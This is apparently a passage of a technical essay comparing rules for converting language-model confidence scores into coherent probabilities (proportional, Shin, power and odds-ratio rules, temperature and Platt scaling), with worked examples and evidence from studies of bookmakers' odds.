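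Wang and Stengel-Eskin justify suggestibility on the grounds that a claim's appearance in the prompt may count in its favour. This reasoning therefore supports the odds-ratio rule rather than division by the total. The two rules nearly agree when every credence is small, because the odds of an unlikely claim are close to its probability, but they differ when one claim is a strong favourite. Under the odds-ratio rule, suggestion inflated D by a factor of 2.5 and A by only 1.16, and no score can exceed one.

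**Shin's formula.** The economist Hyun Song Shin imagined that a share z of bettors are insiders who know the winner in advance. If everyone else bets in proportion to the true probabilities, then a winning option with probability p will have attracted a share z + (1 − z)p of the money. With 2% insiders, an outsider with a 1% chance attracts 3% of the money when it wins, about three times what it would attract without insiders. For a favourite with a 70% chance, the share rises only from 70% to 70.6%. The bookmaker therefore shortens the odds on outsiders most, and the odds that maximize profit satisfy

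q = √(S · (zp + (1 − z)p²))

Solving this for p gives the formula in the table. To find z when there are more than two options, the evaluator starts with z = 0 and repeatedly calculates

z = [Σ√(z² + 4(1 − z)q²/S) − 2] / (n − 2)

For the four scores, this gives 0.183, then 0.186, and settles at 0.188. The square root for option A is then 1.383. Subtracting 0.188 and dividing by 1.623 gives a probability of 0.736.

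A language model has no insiders betting against it, so for model scores z is only a constant that makes the converted probabilities sum to one. The formula may still describe the inflation well if small credences are inflated by a much larger factor than large ones for some other reason. In the example, D's score is 5.5 times its converted probability, and A's is 1.2 times.

**Equal standard errors.** Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, assume that a bookmaker wants the same profit whichever outcome occurs, which requires the money bet on each outcome to be proportional to its inverse odds. They treat q as an estimate from a number of bets proportional to q, which gives a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/q) = √(1 − q). Their rule lowers every score by the same number of standard errors, so that the bookmaker is equally confident of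 a profit on each outcome.

In the example, t is 0.131. The rule takes 0.041 from A and 0.128 from D, which again makes D negative. Goto and colleagues switch to proportional rescaling when this happens. They needed this for fewer than 0.1% of the odds in a collection covering 90,014 football matches, because bookmakers' excesses are small. Model scores often have a much larger excess, and the switch can then cause abrupt jumps. With three options scored 0.90, 0.30 and 0.15, subtraction makes the last one negative, so the method divides by the total and gives the favourite 0.667. If the last score is 0.16, subtraction leaves it just above zero, and the favourite gets 0.845 even though a rival's score has risen.

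Proportional rescaling was the least accurate of these odds-only methods in tests by Goto and colleagues. That result may not carry over to language models, because a bookmaker's reasons for inflating the probabilities of some outcomes more than others may not apply to them.

The power and odds-ratio rules handle scores of exactly 1.00 badly, and models often give such scores. No finite k or c can lower a score of 1.00, so that option stays at 1 and all the others must go to zero. If two options have scores of 1.00, neither rule has a solution. The evaluator can replace 1.00 with a slightly smaller number, but the result depends on the number chosen. If A's score were 1.00 and the other three were unchanged, the odds-ratio rule would give A 0.92 after replacing 1.00 with 0.99, and 0.97 after replacing it with 0.999. Proportional rescaling needs no replacement and would give A 0.67.

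### Shin's rule with two options

With two options, Shin's rule is the same as equal subtraction. Squaring the equation for q and subtracting the second option's version from the first gives

q₁² − q₂² = S · (p₁ − p₂) · [z + (1 − z)(p₁ + p₂)]

Since p₁ + p₂ = 1, the square brackets equal one. The left side is (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂), which is S(q₁ − q₂). Cancelling S leaves

q₁ − q₂ = p₁ − p₂

The conversion therefore keeps the difference between the scores, so it must subtract half the excess from each to reduce their total to one. For example, if a model gives a statement 0.80 and its negation 0.40, both rules give 0.70 and 0.30, with z = 0.206. Proportional rescaling gives 0.667 and 0.333.

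Because of this equivalence, tests on true-or-false questions cannot distinguish the insider model from the much simpler assumption of equal additions. The two rules give different probabilities only when there are three or more options. In cases such as the four-option example, Shin's rule keeps every probability positive.

### When the scores sum to less than one

Every formula can also raise scores that sum to less than one, but the ranking of the methods then reverses. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 sum to 0.80. Proportional rescaling gives the leading option a probability of 0.625, the highest of any method here. The odds-ratio rule gives 0.590, the power rule 0.562 and equal addition 0.550. Shin's formula gives 0.573, but only if z, the share of insiders, is about −0.06, and a negative share has no meaning.

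DINCO leaves such scores alone, which is sensible when the model has generated the candidates itself. It is harder to defend when the options are certain to cover every possibility, as a statement and its negation do. Li and colleagues gave such pairs to Qwen3.8 27B and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The two "yes" scores added up to only 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model answered "no" to both the statement and its negation. Because one of the two must be true, leaving the scores unchanged would preserve a contradiction.

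When the researchers asked the same model to write its probabilities for the same questions, the average total was 1.05. Whether the total was too high or too low therefore depended on how they obtained the scores. Suggestibility cannot explain a total of 0.74, because it raises confidence in whatever claim the model sees. If the set of options is complete and the total falls short of one, an evaluator can still adjust the scores to sum to one, but has no reason to assume that the rule suited to an excess also suits a shortfall.

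### The nearest coherent distribution

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how someone should repair credences that break the laws of probability. One answer is to move to the closest set of credences that obeys those laws. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers this repair with two measures of distance, and Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, add others. This approach seems to avoid assumptions about bookmakers or suggestible models, but the result depends on the distance measure.

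The derivations all have the same form. Choose any increasing function g and define the distance between a probability p and a score q as

d(p, q) = ∫ (g(x) − g(q)) dx, from x = q to x = p

The derivative of this distance with respect to p is g(p) − g(q). If the probabilities must sum to one, the total distance is smallest when this derivative is the same for every option. The nearest coherent distribution therefore shifts g(q) by the same amount for every option, as long as no probability reaches zero.

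| Function g(p) | Distance for each option | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2p | (p − q)² | Equal subtraction |
| ln p | p ln(p/q) − p + q | Proportional |
| ln(p / (1 − p)) | p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) | Odds ratio |
| −ln(−ln p) | no simple formula | Power |

The second distance is a generalized form of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Subtracting a constant from every ln q divides every q by the same number, which is proportional rescaling. The third distance treats each option as its own yes-or-no question and adds up the KL divergences. Hess and Levine show that using it shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. In the power rule, ln p = k ln q, so every −ln(−ln q) falls by ln k. Shin's rule cannot fit in the table because it matches equal subtraction with two options but not with more, and no single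 g can produce both results.

Minimizing the squared distance also removes the negative probability, because a coherent distribution cannot contain one. The nearest coherent distribution sets D to zero and subtracts a third of the remaining 0.35 excess from each of the other three options, giving 0.783, 0.183, 0.033 and 0.

Because KL divergence is not symmetric, swapping p and q in the sum of yes-or-no divergences gives a different rule, under which q − p is proportional to p(1 − p). In the running example, A becomes 0.719 instead of 0.776, and the other options become 0.172, 0.082 and 0.027. Hess and Levine prove that this version gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when each score is a frequency from the same number of independent trials. It would therefore suit an evaluator who asked about each option many times and counted the "yes" replies, provided that the excess was only sampling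 error. With 50 replies per option, an excess of 0.40 would be about four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine restate, seems to offer a stronger reason to choose one rule. For every proper scoring rule, there is a matching distance, and the nearest coherent distribution under that distance scores better than the incoherent scores whichever option turns out to be true. The squared distance matches the Brier score:

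| True option | Brier score of raw scores | Brier score of nearest distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.082 |
| B | 1.325 | 1.282 |
| C | 1.625 | 1.582 |
| D | 1.825 | 1.648 |

The improvement is guaranteed whichever option is correct. Proportional rescaling lacks this guarantee for the Brier score. If A is true, it worsens the score from 0.125 to 0.186 because it lowers the favourite's probability so much. But the theorem applies to every proper scoring rule. If the evaluator instead adds up the log losses on the four yes-or-no questions, the odds-ratio rule is the one that always beats the raw scores. The theorem gives a good reason to make the scores coherent and to match the distance to the scoring rule, but it doesn't determine which scoring rule to use. It also compares forecasts with outcomes, so it can't show which correction rule recovers the credences behind the scores.

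Another possible test is whether a rule gives the same result when the evaluator averages repeated queries before or after converting them. *A dilemma for judgment aggregation* (2017) points out that this, too, depends on the distance. Suppose a model gives two options 0.90 and 0.90 the first time, and 0.90 and 0.10 the second time. With arithmetic averages, equal subtraction gives the first option 0.70 in either order, while proportional rescaling gives 0.70 if the evaluator converts first and 0.643 if they average first. With geometric averages, the proportional rule is instead the one unaffected by the order, so the evaluator has to choose a kind of average before the test can favor either rule.

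Coherence requires only that the probabilities sum to one, which isn't enough to determine the four unknown credences behind four options. Each distance measure therefore adds an assumption about how the scores differ from the credences: by equal amounts, by equal factors or by equal shifts in log-odds. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence beyond the four scores, either about how the model produces its confidences or about how often its answers are right.

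## Fitting the conversion to known outcomes

Many researchers collect questions with known answers and learn the conversion by comparing the model's scores with those answers, rather than trusting a formula in advance.

### Temperature scaling

The most common method learns a single number. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a calibration test that Cox devised in 1958, and credit a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues with popularizing it for neural networks. The evaluator:

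1. sets aside some questions with known answers, which play no part in the later evaluation;
2. records the logits of the options on each question;
3. divides the logits by a trial temperature T, applies the softmax and averages the log loss over the questions;
4. tries other values of T and keeps the one with the lowest loss;
5. uses that temperature on new questions.

The search is easy because the loss normally has a single minimum as a function of 1/T. At that minimum, the average log loss equals the loss expected under the adjusted probabilities, so the model is wrong about as often and as badly as its probabilities imply. But if the model answers every question in the set correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit would make the model certain of everything. If the set was too small to contain an error, Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below one.

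An evaluator who has only probabilities can still use the method. Each logit equals ln p plus a shared constant, so dividing by T and exponentiating gives p^(1/T) times a factor that cancels:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Temperature scaling therefore raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, this means taking the square roots of the earlier letter probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which are 0.837, 0.387, 0.316 and 0.224. Dividing these by their sum, 1.764, gives 0.474, 0.220, 0.179 and 0.127.

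The ranking of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits guarantees this.

### The fitted power model for betting odds

Goto and colleagues fit a one-parameter model to past football results. The model raises the inverse of each outcome's odds to a power β and rescales the values to sum to one. They chose β to make the actual results as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing log loss. This is temperature scaling with β = 1/T. Their fitted exponents were slightly above one, so the equivalent temperatures are slightly below one.

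The scores don't have to sum to one beforehand, because dividing them all by the same total has no effect on the result. The method can therefore convert the separate confidences of 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 directly:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.260 | 0.184 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.214 | 0.107 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.721 | 0.183 | 0.077 | 0.019 |
| 0.577 | 0.833 | 0.124 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

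A temperature of 1 gives proportional rescaling, and a temperature of 0.577 gives the parameter-free power conversion. Unlike that conversion, a fitted model uses one exponent for all questions, estimated from the known outcomes.

### Platt scaling

For a single confidence, the two options are "right" and "wrong", and temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) derives. Suppose a model always states 0.90 and is right 75% of the time. Its stated odds are 9 to 1, and its actual odds are 3 to 1. Dividing the log-odds by 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns 9 into 3, so the fitted temperature is 2.

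No temperature can move a confidence of 0.50, whose log-odds are zero. Platt scaling fixes this by adding a shift:

ln(new p / (1 − new p)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −0.85, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.56 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.30. As long as a is positive, the conversion keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive value of a in all 22 combinations of model and task.

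The odds-ratio rule is a special case with a = 1 and a separate b for each question (b = −0.96 in the running example). Platt scaling fits one b for all questions, so the converted confidences for a question's options may still need rescaling.

### Applying the softmax twice

Stated distributions invite a mistake. Temperature scaling expects logits, and an evaluator who has only stated probabilities may put them through the softmax as if they were logits. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, showed what goes wrong. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and e, and no option can end up more than e times as probable as another. With K options, every result q must satisfy

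1 / (K − 1 + e) ≤ q ≤ e / (K − 1 + e)

Applying softmax to values that are already probabilities flattens them. A probability of 1 becomes 0.475 with four options and 0.044 with 60. The distribution 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 becomes 0.378, 0.218, 0.207 and 0.197.

Fitting a temperature afterwards hides the problem without solving it. On film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident and needed a temperature above one, but the second softmax flattened them so much that the fitted temperature was 0.31. With two options, that fit maps stated probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.930, 0.959 and 0.962, so it greatly shrinks the difference between odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1.

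Taking logarithms first fixes this. The softmax of ln p / T equals the power formula above, and it also rescales replies whose probabilities don't sum to one. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues tested this method on three models and three classification tasks: film reviews with two labels, short texts with six emotions, and requests to a voice assistant with 60 possible intents.

| Task | Model | Fitted temperature | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
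|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Claude 2 | 1.12 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Film reviews | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Film reviews | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.39 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Emotions | Claude 2 | 1.26 | 0.071 | 0.033 |
| Emotions | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Emotions | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.75 | 0.169 | 0.049 |
| Intents | Claude 2 | 1.53 | 0.145 | 0.072 |
| Intents | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.67 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
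| Intents | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.65 | 0.153 | 0.100 |

In seven of the nine cases, the temperature was above 1, which fits the usual finding that models are overconfident. Claude 3 Sonnet's probabilities needed sharpening on two tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that flattening always helps.

Its result on emotions also shows that expected calibration error can mislead. Sharpening halved the error but raised the log loss from 2.11 to 2.30. Giving all six emotions equal probability would have scored 1.79, so the model's distribution was worse than an even split even before sharpening. The model probably gave the true emotion a probability near zero in some cases, and sharpening made those cases worse while improving the calibration of the most probable emotion.

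Zeros cause trouble here too, because they have no logarithm. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model whose probabilities were published to four decimals. On questions with at least 11 options, 99% of the items had an option at exactly zero, which the recipe replaces with one billionth. The fitted temperature for these questions was 4.20, high enough that the choice of replacement greatly affects the result. Suppose one option has a probability of 1 and ten others have zero. Replacing the zeros with one billionth gives the top option 0.93 after scaling. Replacing them with 0.00005, about the largest value that rounds to zero at four decimals, gives it 0.51.

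### Calibrators that learn more than one number

A single temperature or a Platt curve treats all answers with the same score alike. Newer methods use more information.

**The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator.** Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, calibrate a language model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. A second language model, with only a billion parameters, takes the question and the first model's stated forecast as input. It outputs a mixture of beta distributions, which are curves over the possible values of a probability. The mean of this mixture becomes the new forecast. Training on outcomes alone can't determine how wide the mixture should be, because the log loss depends only on the mean, so they also train the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts.

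They trained it on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. These are the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, achieved most of the improvement in calibration. The calibrator's clearest advantage is in AUROC, which Platt scaling cannot raise. The average human forecast was still far better, with a Brier score of 0.061.

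**Calibration without known answers.** *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known answers with a second model that is less accurate but better calibrated. In the paper's example, a strong model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. A calibrated reference model always gives 50%, so the strong model's average is too low and it must be miscalibrated. The method makes the smallest change to the strong model's forecasts, measured by squared distance, that removes this contradiction. The new forecasts are 20% and 80%. If the reference is calibrated, this change lowers the expected squared error by 0.01, however the outcomes are divided between the two groups.

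A base language model can serve as the reference for its post-trained version. The table gives calibration errors on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked subset of MMLU.

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected without answers | Temperature scaling with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

The method did much worse than temperature scaling on Llama, whose base model had unusually many low-confidence answers and so provided a poor reference. Across both question sets, temperature scaling had the lower Brier score in four of six comparisons. Known answers are still worth having, but the method is useful when there are none. *DiCal* (2026) also uses the pretrained model in place of known answers, but only to fit a single temperature.

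**Auxiliary calibrators.** Xia and colleagues trained a small text classifier to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer is right. They trained one version on a single model's answers and another on several models' answers, using about 1,000 to 2,000 questions from each set. In the count of first places, raw token probability had 107, token probability after Platt scaling had 158, and the classifier trained on several models had 228. With a different training loss, the single-model version came out ahead, and no method was best throughout.

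### Correcting the error or correcting the report

The main objection is that a fitted conversion may correct the model's mistakes instead of revealing its credences. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) notes that, under a strictly proper loss, the best possible map gives the probability of the outcome given the model's report. This is the probability that an evaluator who has seen the model's record would assign. If a model is nearly certain of a set of popular misconceptions, a fitted map might turn its 0.99 into 0.60, which is a good estimate of its accuracy but not of its credence.

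This objection is very strong against the larger calibrators. When Dai and colleagues withheld the first model's forecast, their calibrator still had a Brier score of 0.140, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's own 0.146, so its output is partly its own forecast. The classifier built by Xia and colleagues receives only the text of the answer, never the model's confidence.

Temperature scaling is easier to defend because it fits only one number, which can't contain knowledge about particular questions, and it keeps the model's own ordering of the options. If post-training has made a model's probabilities too extreme, this small correction may simply undo that. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) similarly justifies recalibrating people's judgements on the grounds that it separates the information in a judgement from distorted use of the probability scale.

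There is some evidence of such distortion in models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a forecasting model that was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93. A probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations, had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* likewise attributes the problem to a failure to read out signals already inside the model. But researchers train these probes to predict correctness, so a probe is itself a conversion fitted to outcomes. Its lower error shows that the model contained better information than it stated, but not necessarily that the model believed something different.

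Outcome data alone can't settle the matter. Consider two models that both state 0.90 and are both right 75% of the time:

- The first has a credence of 0.90, reports it honestly and is overconfident.
- The second has a well-calibrated credence of 0.75 and exaggerates when it reports.

Both models produce the same data and the same fitted temperature of 2, which converts 0.90 to 0.75. That is the second model's credence but not the first's. The evaluator needs to know how reports relate to credences, but the data only show how reports relate to accuracy. Any distortion in one step can produce the same data as a distortion in the other, so a larger sample doesn't help.

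The difficulty goes away if the evaluator already knows what the credence should be. Offerman and colleagues used this approach with people in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009). As *Lossed in translation* recounts, 93 subjects reported on events whose objective probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 1, and were rewarded using a quadratic score like the Brier score. They reported a probability of 0.5 more than three times as often as they should have. Because the probabilities were objective, the researchers could separate distortion in reporting from ignorance about the events. An evaluator could fit a correction to a model's stated confidence on questions about dice or marbles, then apply it to questions of fact. This would require assuming that the model distorts both kinds of report in the same way.

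Any correction that preserves the order of a model's confidence reports is limited when most of those reports are near the maximum. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The best such correction then converts nearly all the reports to a single probability close to the model's overall accuracy.

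### When the questions change

A fitted map is reliable only for questions like those used to fit it. The hard-easy effect can make the error on other questions large. In the eleven-model study of stated confidence, the models averaged 84% confidence and 59% accuracy on the logic puzzles, and 82% confidence and 94% accuracy on the reading passages. If every question matched these averages, the puzzles would need a temperature of about 4.6 and the passages one of about 0.55. Using the puzzles' temperature on the passages would lower confidence from 0.82 to 0.58, even though 94% of the answers were correct.

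This instability also bears on the dispute about credences. If the conversion only undid a fixed amount of exaggeration in the scores, one temperature should work for both sets. The sets need very different temperatures, which suggests that the fit is correcting at least some errors of judgement, unless the amount of exaggeration varies with the material.

The right temperature also depends on the number of options. The recipe that had a temperature of 4.20 for questions with 11 or more options needed one below 1 for questions with three to five. The system had already applied other temperatures before these, so they partly correct earlier bad settings, but a single temperature for all questions would clearly have failed.

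Dai and colleagues tested for this problem by applying their fitted maps to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction platform. The table lists the calibration errors.

| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.059 | 0.061 |

On Kalshi, both models did worse with Platt scaling than with no correction. One likely reason is that its shift reflected how often events happened on the original platforms, and that rate may differ on Kalshi. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes each question as input, so it can adjust to the subject, although Kalshi is a fairly easy test because it is the same general kind of platform as the original two.

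Other studies also found trouble when the questions changed:

- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling only partly corrected Mistral 7B's overconfidence on questions unlike those used for fitting.
- In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a calibrator built on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when the researchers moved it between sets of mathematics questions.

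Methods with formal guarantees have the same limit. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) applies a *Venn–Abers predictor* to yes-or-no questions. The predictor fits a rising step function to the known outcomes twice, first assuming that the new answer is "no" and then that it is "yes", giving probabilities p₀ and p₁. A wide gap between them suggests that the data are sparse. The evaluator can combine them as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), so 0.70 and 0.76 become 0.72. The method gave better calibration than temperature scaling with Llama 2 7B, but its guarantee assumes that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the subject or difficulty of the questions changes.

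## Whether the excess falls evenly: evidence from bookmakers' odds

An evaluator who has no known outcomes, or who doubts that a fitted map will suit new questions, has to use a fixed rule to remove the excess. Proportional rescaling assumes that the excess falls evenly, meaning that the same factor inflated every score. The Shin, power and odds-ratio rules assume that the factor was larger for unlikely options than for likely ones. For the scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, proportional rescaling gives option A a probability of 0.64, while the other rules give it as much as 0.83.

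The four scores aren't enough to settle the dispute, but statisticians have compared the rules using bookmakers' odds for many thousands of matches, which provides outside evidence.

### Overround and the favourite-longshot bias

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.50 on a home win in a football match, 4.20 on a draw and 6.50 on an away win. The inverse odds sum to 1.059, so the overround is 5.9%.

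| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1.50 | 4.20 | 6.50 | |
| Inverse odds | 0.667 | 0.238 | 0.154 | 1.059 |
| Proportional | 0.630 | 0.225 | 0.145 | 1 |
| Shin | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.137 | 1 |
| Power | 0.649 | 0.216 | 0.135 | 1 |

A bet's average payout per unit staked is its probability of winning multiplied by its odds. If the proportional probabilities are right, a bettor loses 5.5% on average whichever result they back. If Shin's are right, the bettor loses an average of 3.6% on the home win, 7.6% on the draw and 10.8% on the away win. Comparing average losses on likely and unlikely outcomes therefore tests whether the excess falls evenly.

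The excess usually falls unevenly. The psychologist Richard Griffith reported in 1949 that bettors at American racetracks got worse value from outsiders than from favourites, and researchers have since found this *favourite-longshot bias* in many sports. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, measured it on 84,230 European football matches and 58,112 professional tennis matches. They sorted the possible bets into ten groups by their proportional probability. In football, bets in the least likely group lost 17% of the money staked and bets in the most likely group lost 2%. In tennis, the losses were 23% and 3%. If the excess had fallen evenly, every group would have lost about 6.5% in football and 5.4% in tennis.

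The errors in the probabilities are smaller than these losses suggest. For the same football matches, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) report in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* that the average proportional probability was 14% in the lowest group and 63% in the highest. The payouts imply that those bets won roughly 12% and 66% of the time, so proportional rescaling was wrong by about two or three percentage points at the extremes.

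Koning and Zijm list different explanations of the bias: bookmakers fear insiders, bettors enjoy risk, or bettors misjudge small probabilities. The comparisons of rules don't depend on which explanation is right. They require only many events, public results and an excess visible in the prices, all of which betting odds provide. Bookmakers also lose money if their prices are badly wrong, so the underlying forecasts are good.

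### Results on real odds

Most comparisons favor other methods over proportional rescaling. Erik Štrumbelj's 2014 study used the ranked probability score, which, when the home team wins, penalizes forecasting a draw less than forecasting an away win. According to Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, Štrumbelj found Shin's rule better overall than both proportional rescaling and regression on past results. Koning and Zijm report that Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) compared four methods on tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing, and also found Shin's rule more accurate than proportional rescaling. According to the R Project's guide to *implied*, a software package containing many of these methods, the proportional method tends to be the least accurate.

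Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, compared the power rule with proportional rescaling on 8,999 English football matches with odds from eight bookmakers, and 10,087 tennis matches with odds from four. The power rule had the lower Brier score on all twelve sets of odds. The largest improvement was about 0.0006 per match in football and 0.0012 in tennis. These improvements are small, but similar to the differences between bookmakers.

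They also give an argument for the power rule, which they credit to Victor Khutsishvili. Many bookmakers accept a double bet, which pays only if two separate predictions both come true, and they set its odds by multiplying the two single odds. If the events are independent, the probabilities multiply too. So if a function f turns each probability into odds, it must satisfy

f(pq) = f(p) · f(q)

The only functions that do this and always give odds above one are the powers f(p) = p^(−c) with c positive. The inverse odds are then pᶜ, from which the power rule recovers p exactly. The argument is idealized because it assumes that the bookmaker uses the same function for every outcome in a match.

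Goto and colleagues made the largest comparison, using 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024. The table gives the average log loss for each bookmaker. "Shin, separate shares" is a variant that estimates a separate share of insiders for each outcome.

| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Shin, separate shares | Power | Equal standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
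| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

Proportional rescaling ranked last for all five bookmakers. The equal standard errors rule, which Goto and colleagues devised, ranked first for three of them, and the power rule ranked first for the other two.

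The differences are tiny. The widest gap, for Interwetten, is 0.0013, which means the best rule gave the actual result a probability about 0.13% higher in relative terms than proportional rescaling did. Giving each outcome a probability of one third would produce a log loss of 1.0986, so the information in the odds improves the score more than 70 times as much as the choice of rule does. The gaps among the other rules are smaller still, so these results are much better evidence on whether the excess is uneven than on which uneven rule is best.

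A small average difference between conversion rules can still matter. Sports economists use converted odds to measure how uncertain a match is, for example to study whether close contests draw larger crowds. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that the rules differed enough to produce contradictory conclusions in such work.

Goto and colleagues fitted a power model whose exponents ranged from 1.06 for Pinnacle to 1.15 for Interwetten, whereas an even excess would imply an exponent of 1. In the example, these exponents would raise the probability of a home win from 0.630 to between 0.646 and 0.671. Before rescaling, the adjusted numbers summed to between 0.95 and 0.98 on average, so the fitted exponents were slightly larger than those of the power rule.

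The published scores can't be used to compare the fitted model with the fixed rules, because the two sets of scores probably come from different matches. For Bet365, the fitted model's log loss is 1.00375, slightly worse than the 1.00372 for proportional rescaling. Proportional rescaling is the fitted model with an exponent of 1, so a properly fitted exponent can't do worse on the matches used to fit it.

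Koning and Zijm instead asked whether each rule's probabilities are unbiased. They took Bet365's odds on home wins in 6,840 matches in the English Premier League and the same number in La Liga, Spain's top division. For each rule, they fitted what amounts to a Platt curve to the results and tested whether it differed from no correction. They then repeated the test with a more flexible curve and, for the Premier League, with information about the home team's recent form and whether the match was at a weekend. They treated a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of bias.

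| Test | Premier League, proportional | Premier League, Shin | La Liga, proportional | La Liga, Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple curve | 0.050 | 0.219 | below 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Flexible curve | 0.071 | 0.175 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Simple curve, form and weekend | 0.007 | 0.035 | not reported | not reported |

They conclude that Shin's rule is unbiased in the Premier League and that both rules are biased in La Liga. The English result is less clear-cut than the Spanish one, because proportional rescaling fails only the last test, and Shin's rule would fail it too at the more common threshold of 0.05. In La Liga, on the simple curve, home teams with a proportional probability of 0.70 won about 74% of the time, and those with a Shin probability of 0.70 won about 72%, so Shin's rule removed only some of the bias.

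These studies are not fully independent. Vovk and Zhdanov, Koning and Zijm, Hegarty and Whelan, and Goto and colleagues all took their football odds from the same public website, football-data.co.uk, and many of the matches overlap. Different bookmakers also set similar odds on the same match, so performing best on twelve sets of odds is weaker evidence for a rule than performing best in twelve independent tests.

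### Where proportional rescaling holds up

Proportional rescaling did well in Australian football. *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices*, a post on the sports-statistics blog Matter of Stats, compared several rules by log score on 2,375 games with two possible results. For closing prices, the last ones before the game, the author chose the proportional rule. Its probabilities were well calibrated throughout the range, and it did well even in games with a heavy favourite. For opening prices, it did poorly in a few seasons.

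A sample of 2,375 games could easily miss a real bias. Suppose every game had inverse odds of 0.90 and 0.15, and the correct rule was to subtract equal amounts, which for two outcomes is also Shin's rule. The correct probabilities would be 0.875 and 0.125, while the proportional rule would give 0.857 and 0.143. Over the whole sample, the correct rule's average log loss would be 0.0014 lower, with a standard error of 0.0010. Most games are more evenly matched, so the rules are even harder to tell apart. At inverse odds of 0.63 and 0.42, for example, the proportional rule gives the favourite 0.600 and equal subtraction gives 0.605.

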